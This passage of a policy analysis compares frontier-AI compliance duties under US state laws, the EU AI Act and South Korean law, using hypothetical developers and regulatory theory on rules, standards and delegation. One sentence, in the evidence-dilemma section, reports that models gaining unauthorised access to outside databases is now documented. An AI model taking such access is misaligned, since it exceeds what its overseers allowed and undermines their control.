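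If the company's revenue passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and loses the American relief. Illinois gives it 90 days before the audit duty starts, but no similar delay for the framework.

### Cedar with a smaller model

Now suppose Cedar has $2 billion in revenue again but trains its only model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The three state laws and South Korea's safety duty no longer apply, though Cedar must still inform South Korean users and label generated content. The EU duties still apply because the training compute is five times the European threshold, unless Cedar persuades the Commission that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones.

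In this case, Cedar would have to send the AI Office a detailed account of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but California could not require anything from it under SB 53. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. Cedar would have no American duties here because only the EU regime covers its model.

Cedar would need to keep counting operations after release, because another 6 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would take the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and bring the model under all three state laws.

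### What the work might cost

The state laws do not estimate the cost of compliance. Neither New York nor Illinois specifies the amount of the fee, and the comparisons by Morrison Foerster, DLA Piper and KPMG list the duties without estimating the hours or money they require.

Any estimate would depend on an assumption about how much testing a developer does, which the laws don't specify. Alder, the hypothetical developer with the strict framework, might spend millions of dollars on its two studies and delay a product by weeks. Birch, whose framework is vague, could comply in California by holding a few staff meetings and writing a truthful summary.

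The filings should take fairly little work, since so many can share the same text. A developer that already complies in California and New York would mostly need to add the audit and a data file for Illinois. DLA Piper sees the three laws as an emerging national standard, which suggests that a fourth similar state would add little work. The work would increase much more if a state required its own tests.

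### Do the costs favour large companies?

Much of the work costs about the same whatever the company earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws require 15 extra staff at $400,000 each and a $2 million audit, for a total of $8 million a year. That is 0.4% of Cedar's revenue, but it would be 1.6% for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A newcomer also has to write its first safety framework, which established developers already have.

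The revenue threshold is the main answer to this concern in the United States, because it spares the smallest firms nearly all the expense. KPMG thinks only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds, although the number could rise rapidly by 2030. Companies with revenue a little above $500 million have the strongest complaint, because they have the same duties as rivals many times their size.

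Sparing small companies also reduces safety, as the trade associations argued when they cited DeepSeek. California's legislature partly conceded this in the act itself, finding that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

The EU made the opposite choice for its most capable models, so its rules are more likely to burden a start-up. Even there, the illustrative $8 million would be less than 3% of the $300 million training run, so for a company training a model of Cedar's size, the price of computing power is a much bigger obstacle than compliance. Near the European threshold, however, Clark put the cost of a training run at about $10 million. A start-up training a model there could spend nearly as much on compliance as on training if it needed the same staff and outside checks.

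## Why the details were left open, and what happens when they are late

Legislators and their advisers have given three main reasons for leaving so much of these laws open. AI changes quickly, companies understand it better than governments do, and there is too little evidence to write good rules. A fourth reason, that a vaguer bill is easier to pass, appears less often in official documents. The reason behind a law matters because the first three are reasons to let someone fill in the details later. A legislature that only wants to avoid a fight can pass a vague law without giving anyone the power to fill in the details.

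### Deciding before or after people act

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set before people act, while a court settles the content of an open-ended standard afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because each company has to predict what a court would decide and the court then has to work it out. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

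Suppose it costs €5 million to work out a rule for how accurate hiring software must be, and that without it, each company spends €100,000 on lawyers and testers to make its own guess. The rule pays for itself once 50 companies use it. Probably far more than 50 companies sell high-risk systems in Europe, but perhaps only a few developers meet the American thresholds for frontier models. On cost alone, the case for detailed rules is stronger for hiring software than for frontier models. Yet the EU has a detailed code for a few dozen model providers, while its standards for everyone else are unfinished.

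Besides comparing costs, Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is. Knowing the requirements in advance matters most when the harm is irreversible. A court could decide after a biological attack that a developer's safeguards had been inadequate, but that would be too late to protect the victims. The size of the possible harm therefore strengthens the case for writing rules in advance, although the case is weaker because there are few frontier developers.

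A vague statute can still give companies a rule in Kaplow's sense if a regulator or standards body publishes the details before the duty starts. If the details are late, companies have only an open-ended standard until they are published. Since January 2026, South Korean developers have had to assess and mitigate risks without a final notice on how to do it.

### "The technology changes too fast"

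The Canadian government used this argument to defend AIDA, and Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology when he vetoed SB 1047. The argument holds only if AI changes faster than a legislature can amend a statute and whoever writes the details instead is faster than the legislature.

The first premise is well supported. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told California's legislators about projections that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much training compute as models in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. A hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10^27 operations, or 20 times California's threshold.

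The second premise has done much worse:

| Change | Who made it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from its expansion into a transparency bill to signature | Legislature and governor | Under 3 months |
| Replacement of New York's RAISE Act, from first signature to second | Legislature and governor | About 3 months |
| Delay of the EU's high-risk duties, from proposal to publication | EU legislature | 8 months |
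| South Korea's enforcement decree | Ministry and president | 12 months |
| First regulations under Canada's AIDA | Minister and cabinet | 24 months (planned) |
| The EU's first AI standard, from request to legal effect | Standards bodies and Commission | 41 months |

The comparison is a little unfair, because postponing a date or copying another state's definitions is easier than writing a technical standard. Legislatures also could not keep up this pace for dozens of technical questions a year. But the table gives little reason to expect a delegated rule to be quicker. Deadlines seem to matter more, since South Korea finished its decree the day before the law took effect.

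Who has to approve a change also matters. Scassa shows that AIDA let the minister make regulations on record-keeping and publication, but left the harder ones to the Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet. These included the definition of a high-impact system and the measures for mitigating harm. The parts most likely to need updating would therefore have needed agreement from the whole cabinet.

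A company's own rules are the quickest to change, but under SB 53 a developer can weaken a promise in them as easily as it can improve a test.

### "Companies know more than legislators"

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so they should be able to find safeguards that work better and cost less than any the government would choose. On this argument, the law should make companies plan for safety but let them decide what the plan contains. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studied this approach in food safety, chemical accidents and pollution.

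They compare requiring a plan with two alternatives: requiring a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney, and limiting a measured result, such as the amount of smoke. Requiring a plan makes most sense when the government cannot cheaply measure the result, and when companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technology to suit them all.

Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well. A regulator cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe the way it measures smoke, and developers' methods change every few months. Hiring software fits less well, because once the authorities had settled who counts as qualified, they could measure how often the software misses qualified women and set a limit.

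The argument also depends on companies using their knowledge for the public's benefit. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. A company first decides whether to make a plan, which costs *C*. It then learns *M*, the value to the company of carrying out the plan, and decides whether to do so. *M* is negative if carrying out the plan costs more than it saves. Without penalties, the company makes a plan only if the expected value of carrying it out, *E(M)*, is greater than *C*, and carries it out only if *M* is positive.

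In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so *E(M)* is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a danger that the government will make the company fix for $2 million, *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not planning. A law that only requires companies to act on what they find can therefore lead them to look less. California's duty to summarise assessments of internal use has a milder version of this problem.

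SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but the penalties may be too small to ensure that it does. The smallest company that counts as large earns about $29 million in three weeks. If waiting three weeks for a second test team cost it 4% of that, it would lose about $1.2 million, more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. Bad publicity and lawsuits would give a company further reason to keep its promise, but the penalty alone might not have made Alder wait.

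Coglianese and Lazer also predict Birch's behaviour. They expect companies to write the plans that cost them least if the regulator cannot judge how well companies plan.

The evidence from food safety is mixed. From the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur, set a limit for each of those points and record whether they stayed within it. In-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those 44 had incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could usually judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Two of the largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan could take them up to five more years.

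Yet *Salmonella* in meat fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes. Still, they suggest that a duty to plan can help even when the plans are poor and the checks are weak.

California may not get the same benefit, because the meat plants also had to meet limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. A laboratory test could therefore reveal a bad plan. The closest equivalent for a frontier model would be a legal limit on how much the model may raise novices' success rate in an uplift study, which no US state has set.

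California, however, has the advantage of supervising only a handful of large developers, whereas the Department of Agriculture had thousands of meat plants. Coglianese and Lazer recommend that regulators get involved early, for instance by approving plans in advance, when the criteria for a good plan are unclear, but they consider this too expensive when there are many sites. Because California's criteria are very unclear and its developers are few, their analysis favours having the state review each framework before a developer relies on it. SB 53 does not provide for such a review.

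### The evidence dilemma

The third argument comes from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, by nearly 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. According to the passage the Assembly committee quoted to legislators, measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". But waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities suddenly jump. The report calls this the evidence dilemma.

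The committee's evidence on biological weapons provided little basis for a rule. It described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens and suggested DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. This was worrying, but the exercise did not compare the students with people using only a search engine, or test whether anyone could do the laboratory work. Legislators therefore could not have used it to choose between a 10-point and a 40-point limit on uplift.

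California's SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws. This makes sense if the evidence is useful and comes soon enough, but the legislature made that less likely by cutting audits and most near-miss reporting from the bill. Reports of near misses are especially valuable for preventing a kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet.

Much of the evidence since then has come from elsewhere, as with the Hugging Face break-in. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks once considered hypothetical, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, are now documented.

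*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could act before the evidence is complete by starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how developers applied the principles, while governments urgently built their own expertise. The law would move towards specific rules as people learned what worked, though some duties could be specific from the start.

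The proposal depends on seven assumptions and acknowledges that anyone who rejects them may prefer more rules from the start. By December 2026 there was some evidence on each assumption.

| Assumption | How it looks now |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true of biological risk; evidence on cyberattacks is much better |
| Many safety practices are new | Partly true; the EU code lists specific security measures, but developers still define dangerous capabilities differently |
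| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Plausible, though outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Supported by reports that four leading developers weakened or dropped promises to pause |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | True; New York's office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 |
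| Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | Doubtful |
| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | Probably true of the largest; less true of a small firm selling hiring software |

The sixth assumption is the most important, because the approach relies on regulators being able to tell good practice from bad, which the meat inspectors often could not do. Coglianese and Lazer point out that whatever makes it hard for a government to write a technical rule may also make it hard to recognise good management. A regulator that cannot tell whether a 25-point rise is acceptable when it writes a rule will not find the question much easier when it reads Birch's framework.

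Schuett and colleagues also recommend combining principles with close oversight. California adopted neither in full, since SB 53 has no general duty to make a model safe and no inspectors. The EU has come closer with Article 55 and the AI Office's power to run its own tests on models.

### Leaving a point open so that a bill can pass

Every specific duty gives opponents something definite to object to. A sponsor who would rather have a weak law than none therefore has reason to remove the parts that attract the most opposition. This explanation is hard to prove, since politicians seldom say they made a bill vague to get it through, but it predicts different choices from the other three explanations.

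A legislature worried about the pace of change would keep a power to update the law. A legislature that thought companies knew much more than the state, or that wanted evidence, would want independent checks on what companies said. SB 53 had both an updating power and audits until legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", as the Assembly committee put it. None of these three reasons explains why a department that can only give advice is better than an Attorney General who can act.

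New York's choice also fits the fourth reason, because the legislature repealed its ban on unreasonable risk instead of having the new oversight office define the term.

It is less clear whose opposition mattered in California. The bill had plenty of votes to spare, and the concessions did not win over the main trade associations. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, and could have vetoed this one, so the sponsors probably made the concessions to avoid another veto. Some supporters also preferred an open-ended law on principle. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

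The fourth reason explains Canada's bill and the EU's high-risk rules less well. The Canadian bill's vagueness gave critics their best argument, that Parliament was voting on a shell, and the government had to add detail to rescue the bill. For high-risk systems, the EU reused a method it had applied to products since 1985, so habit explains that choice at least as well as politics does. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's commentary notes that product-safety lawyers would find the AI Act's template familiar.

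Vague wording can help a bill pass, but it usually only postpones the disagreement. South Korea's National Assembly passed its law without settling how developers should meet the safety duty. Twenty months later, BSA was still arguing with the ministry about what counted as an incident and who was responsible for a modified model.

### Objections to leaving the details to others

Some details are political decisions that unelected people should not make, such as how much more often hiring software may miss qualified women than qualified men. A legislature can make these decisions itself and leave the measurement to experts. For instance, it could set the largest acceptable gap and ask a standards body how many test cases a company needs to measure it reliably.

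Legislators can also adopt a text that already exists. Scassa describes how Canada's earlier private-sector privacy law took its core principles from a model code developed in consultation with many groups. Parliament could therefore read the details before it voted. No comparable text existed for frontier AI when California debated SB 1047 in 2024. A legislature starting now could use the EU's code of practice and set its own risk limit where the code leaves that decision to the provider.

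Industry influence is another common objection. Coglianese and Lazer warn that imprecise criteria make it easier for companies to win over inspectors, who can then interpret the ambiguities in the companies' favour. They also expect private auditors to be somewhat more lenient than government inspectors. But putting every detail in a statute does not prevent industry influence, as the cuts to SB 53 show. The main difference is how much the public can see. California published a list of the cuts and named the groups that opposed the bill, while the EU's standards bodies keep their working documents private. Publishing drafts and comments would help regardless of who writes the rules.

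Companies complain mainly about uncertainty. US food regulators have reduced it by combining general rules with detailed but non-binding guidance. The Food and Drug Administration's guide for fish processors describes a plan that the agency would probably accept. A processor can use other measures if it shows scientifically that they work equally well. The EU's code gives model providers a similar choice. But companies may come to treat the guidance as compulsory and lose the flexibility that the general rule was meant to give them.

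The objection that vague duties are unenforceable is harder to answer. Courts regularly apply vague terms such as "negligence" and "nuisance", and California is relying on nuisance law against OpenAI. But courts usually apply these terms after something has gone wrong, and a case can take years. Regulators can enforce a duty to plan much earlier if the law lists what the plan must contain. An inspector can notice that a plant left a stage of production out of its analysis without knowing the ideal level of *Salmonella*. Similarly, a state could penalise a framework with no thresholds, even if it could not say which threshold was right.

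### How much a legislature may hand over

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, but the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate rulemaking if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has used this test to strike down federal statutes only twice, both times in 1935, and it rejected another challenge in 2025. A federal law that required an agency to set safety standards against named catastrophic risks would probably survive a similar challenge.

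After *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that stretches vague wording faces a greater risk of losing in court. Congress would therefore do better to state plainly that a regulator may set limits on risk than to hope that judges will find that power in a general phrase.

Delegating rulemaking to private bodies is more legally doubtful. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Private auditors can check developers' compliance, but the government should keep final authority over the rules.

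State constitutions set their own limits on what agencies can decide. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the agency had settled a policy question on which legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. A developer could cite that case if New York's AI office tried to ban models above a certain level of uplift, particularly because the legislature has repealed its ban on unreasonable risk.

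The EU treaties let legislators delegate only "non-essential" parts of a law to the Commission, and the law must define the purpose, content, scope and duration of the power. The AI Act grants its delegated powers for five years at a time, and the European Parliament or the national governments can block a delegated act within three months. The Commission can use such an act to raise the 10^25 threshold, but not to create a licensing system for models.

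The EU's Court of Justice also held in *Meroni* (1958) that EU institutions may not give outside bodies wide discretion over policy. This limit helps explain why the Commission has to check a harmonised standard before it takes legal effect. It also supports the Ombudsman's concern about standards bodies making choices about fundamental rights.

### Seven devices for unfinished rules

Legislators expected some of the details to be late or to go out of date, and they used several devices to prepare for that.

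| Device | Where | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default number that an agency can update | EU threshold of 10^25 operations | Companies could use it from the first day; the Commission had made no commitment to change it by April |
| Drafting deadline with a fallback | EU code of practice | Ten weeks late, but ready before the duties began |
| | EU high-risk standards | More than a year late; the Commission has not used its fallback |
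| Delayed start | EU high-risk duties | Now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Grace period | South Korea; EU general-purpose models | The duties applied while fines or enforcement waited at least a year |
| Advisory review | California | First recommendations due on 1 January 2027 |
| Recognition of equivalent federal rules | California, New York and Illinois | Congress has passed no frontier AI law for them to recognise |
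| "Best practice" wording | California, New York and Illinois | Developers still measure the same dangers differently |

**A default number** avoids the worst outcome, a duty that nobody can apply. If the number goes out of date, the law covers too many models or too few, but each developer still knows whether it is covered. The bigger problem is that compute may stop being the right measure. California's working group therefore wanted legislators to allow changes to the measure as well as the value. The EU Act partly allows this. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it can consider test results, the size of the training data or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

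A deadline with a fallback produced both the clearest success, the code, and the clearest failure, the high-risk standards. The start date stayed fixed for the code, so companies had little to gain from delay. The Commission had no plans to step in on the standards, so their drafters had little reason to worry about the fallback, and the EU eventually moved the start date. The code was also easier to finish because fewer people had to agree on it.

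A delayed start and a grace period both give companies more time, but the EU's delay also suspended duties that were already clear, such as keeping logs. Under a grace period, a company selling hiring software would have had to keep logs from August 2026, but would not have been fined for choosing the wrong measure of accuracy. That would have protected job applicants better at little extra cost to the company.

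The EU's grace period for general-purpose models worked reasonably well because it gave providers and the AI Office a year of informal contact before enforcement began. South Korea's grace period is harder to judge because the fines are too small to have had much effect on a large developer anyway.

Advisory reviews are easy to agree on because their recommendations aren't binding. California's review covers only three definitions, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the oversight office recommend changes to any part of the law. Neither state's legislature has to vote on the advice. A stronger version would let a recommendation take effect unless legislators rejected it within a few months, roughly as delegated acts work in the EU.

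**Recognising federal rules** lets a state avoid duplicate work without giving up its own protections. A developer that chooses to follow recognised federal rules on incident reporting must still send New York copies of its reports. If the federal rules later become too weak, the office must withdraw recognition.

Preemption would not give states that control. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have preempted state AI laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that could lead the federal government to withhold funding from states with conflicting AI laws. Several states narrowed their laws, but New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

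"Best practice" wording needs no agency to update it. If developers find a better way to test for biological risk, the practice the law refers to improves too. The New York legislature described safety frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had adopted voluntarily, and then made them compulsory. But practice can also get worse. If most developers drop their promises to pause, a company without one is following common practice.

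California's wording is particularly weak because the act only encourages frontier developers to match best practices in their disclosures. The EU code is more demanding, at least for tests, which must go beyond accepted best practice.
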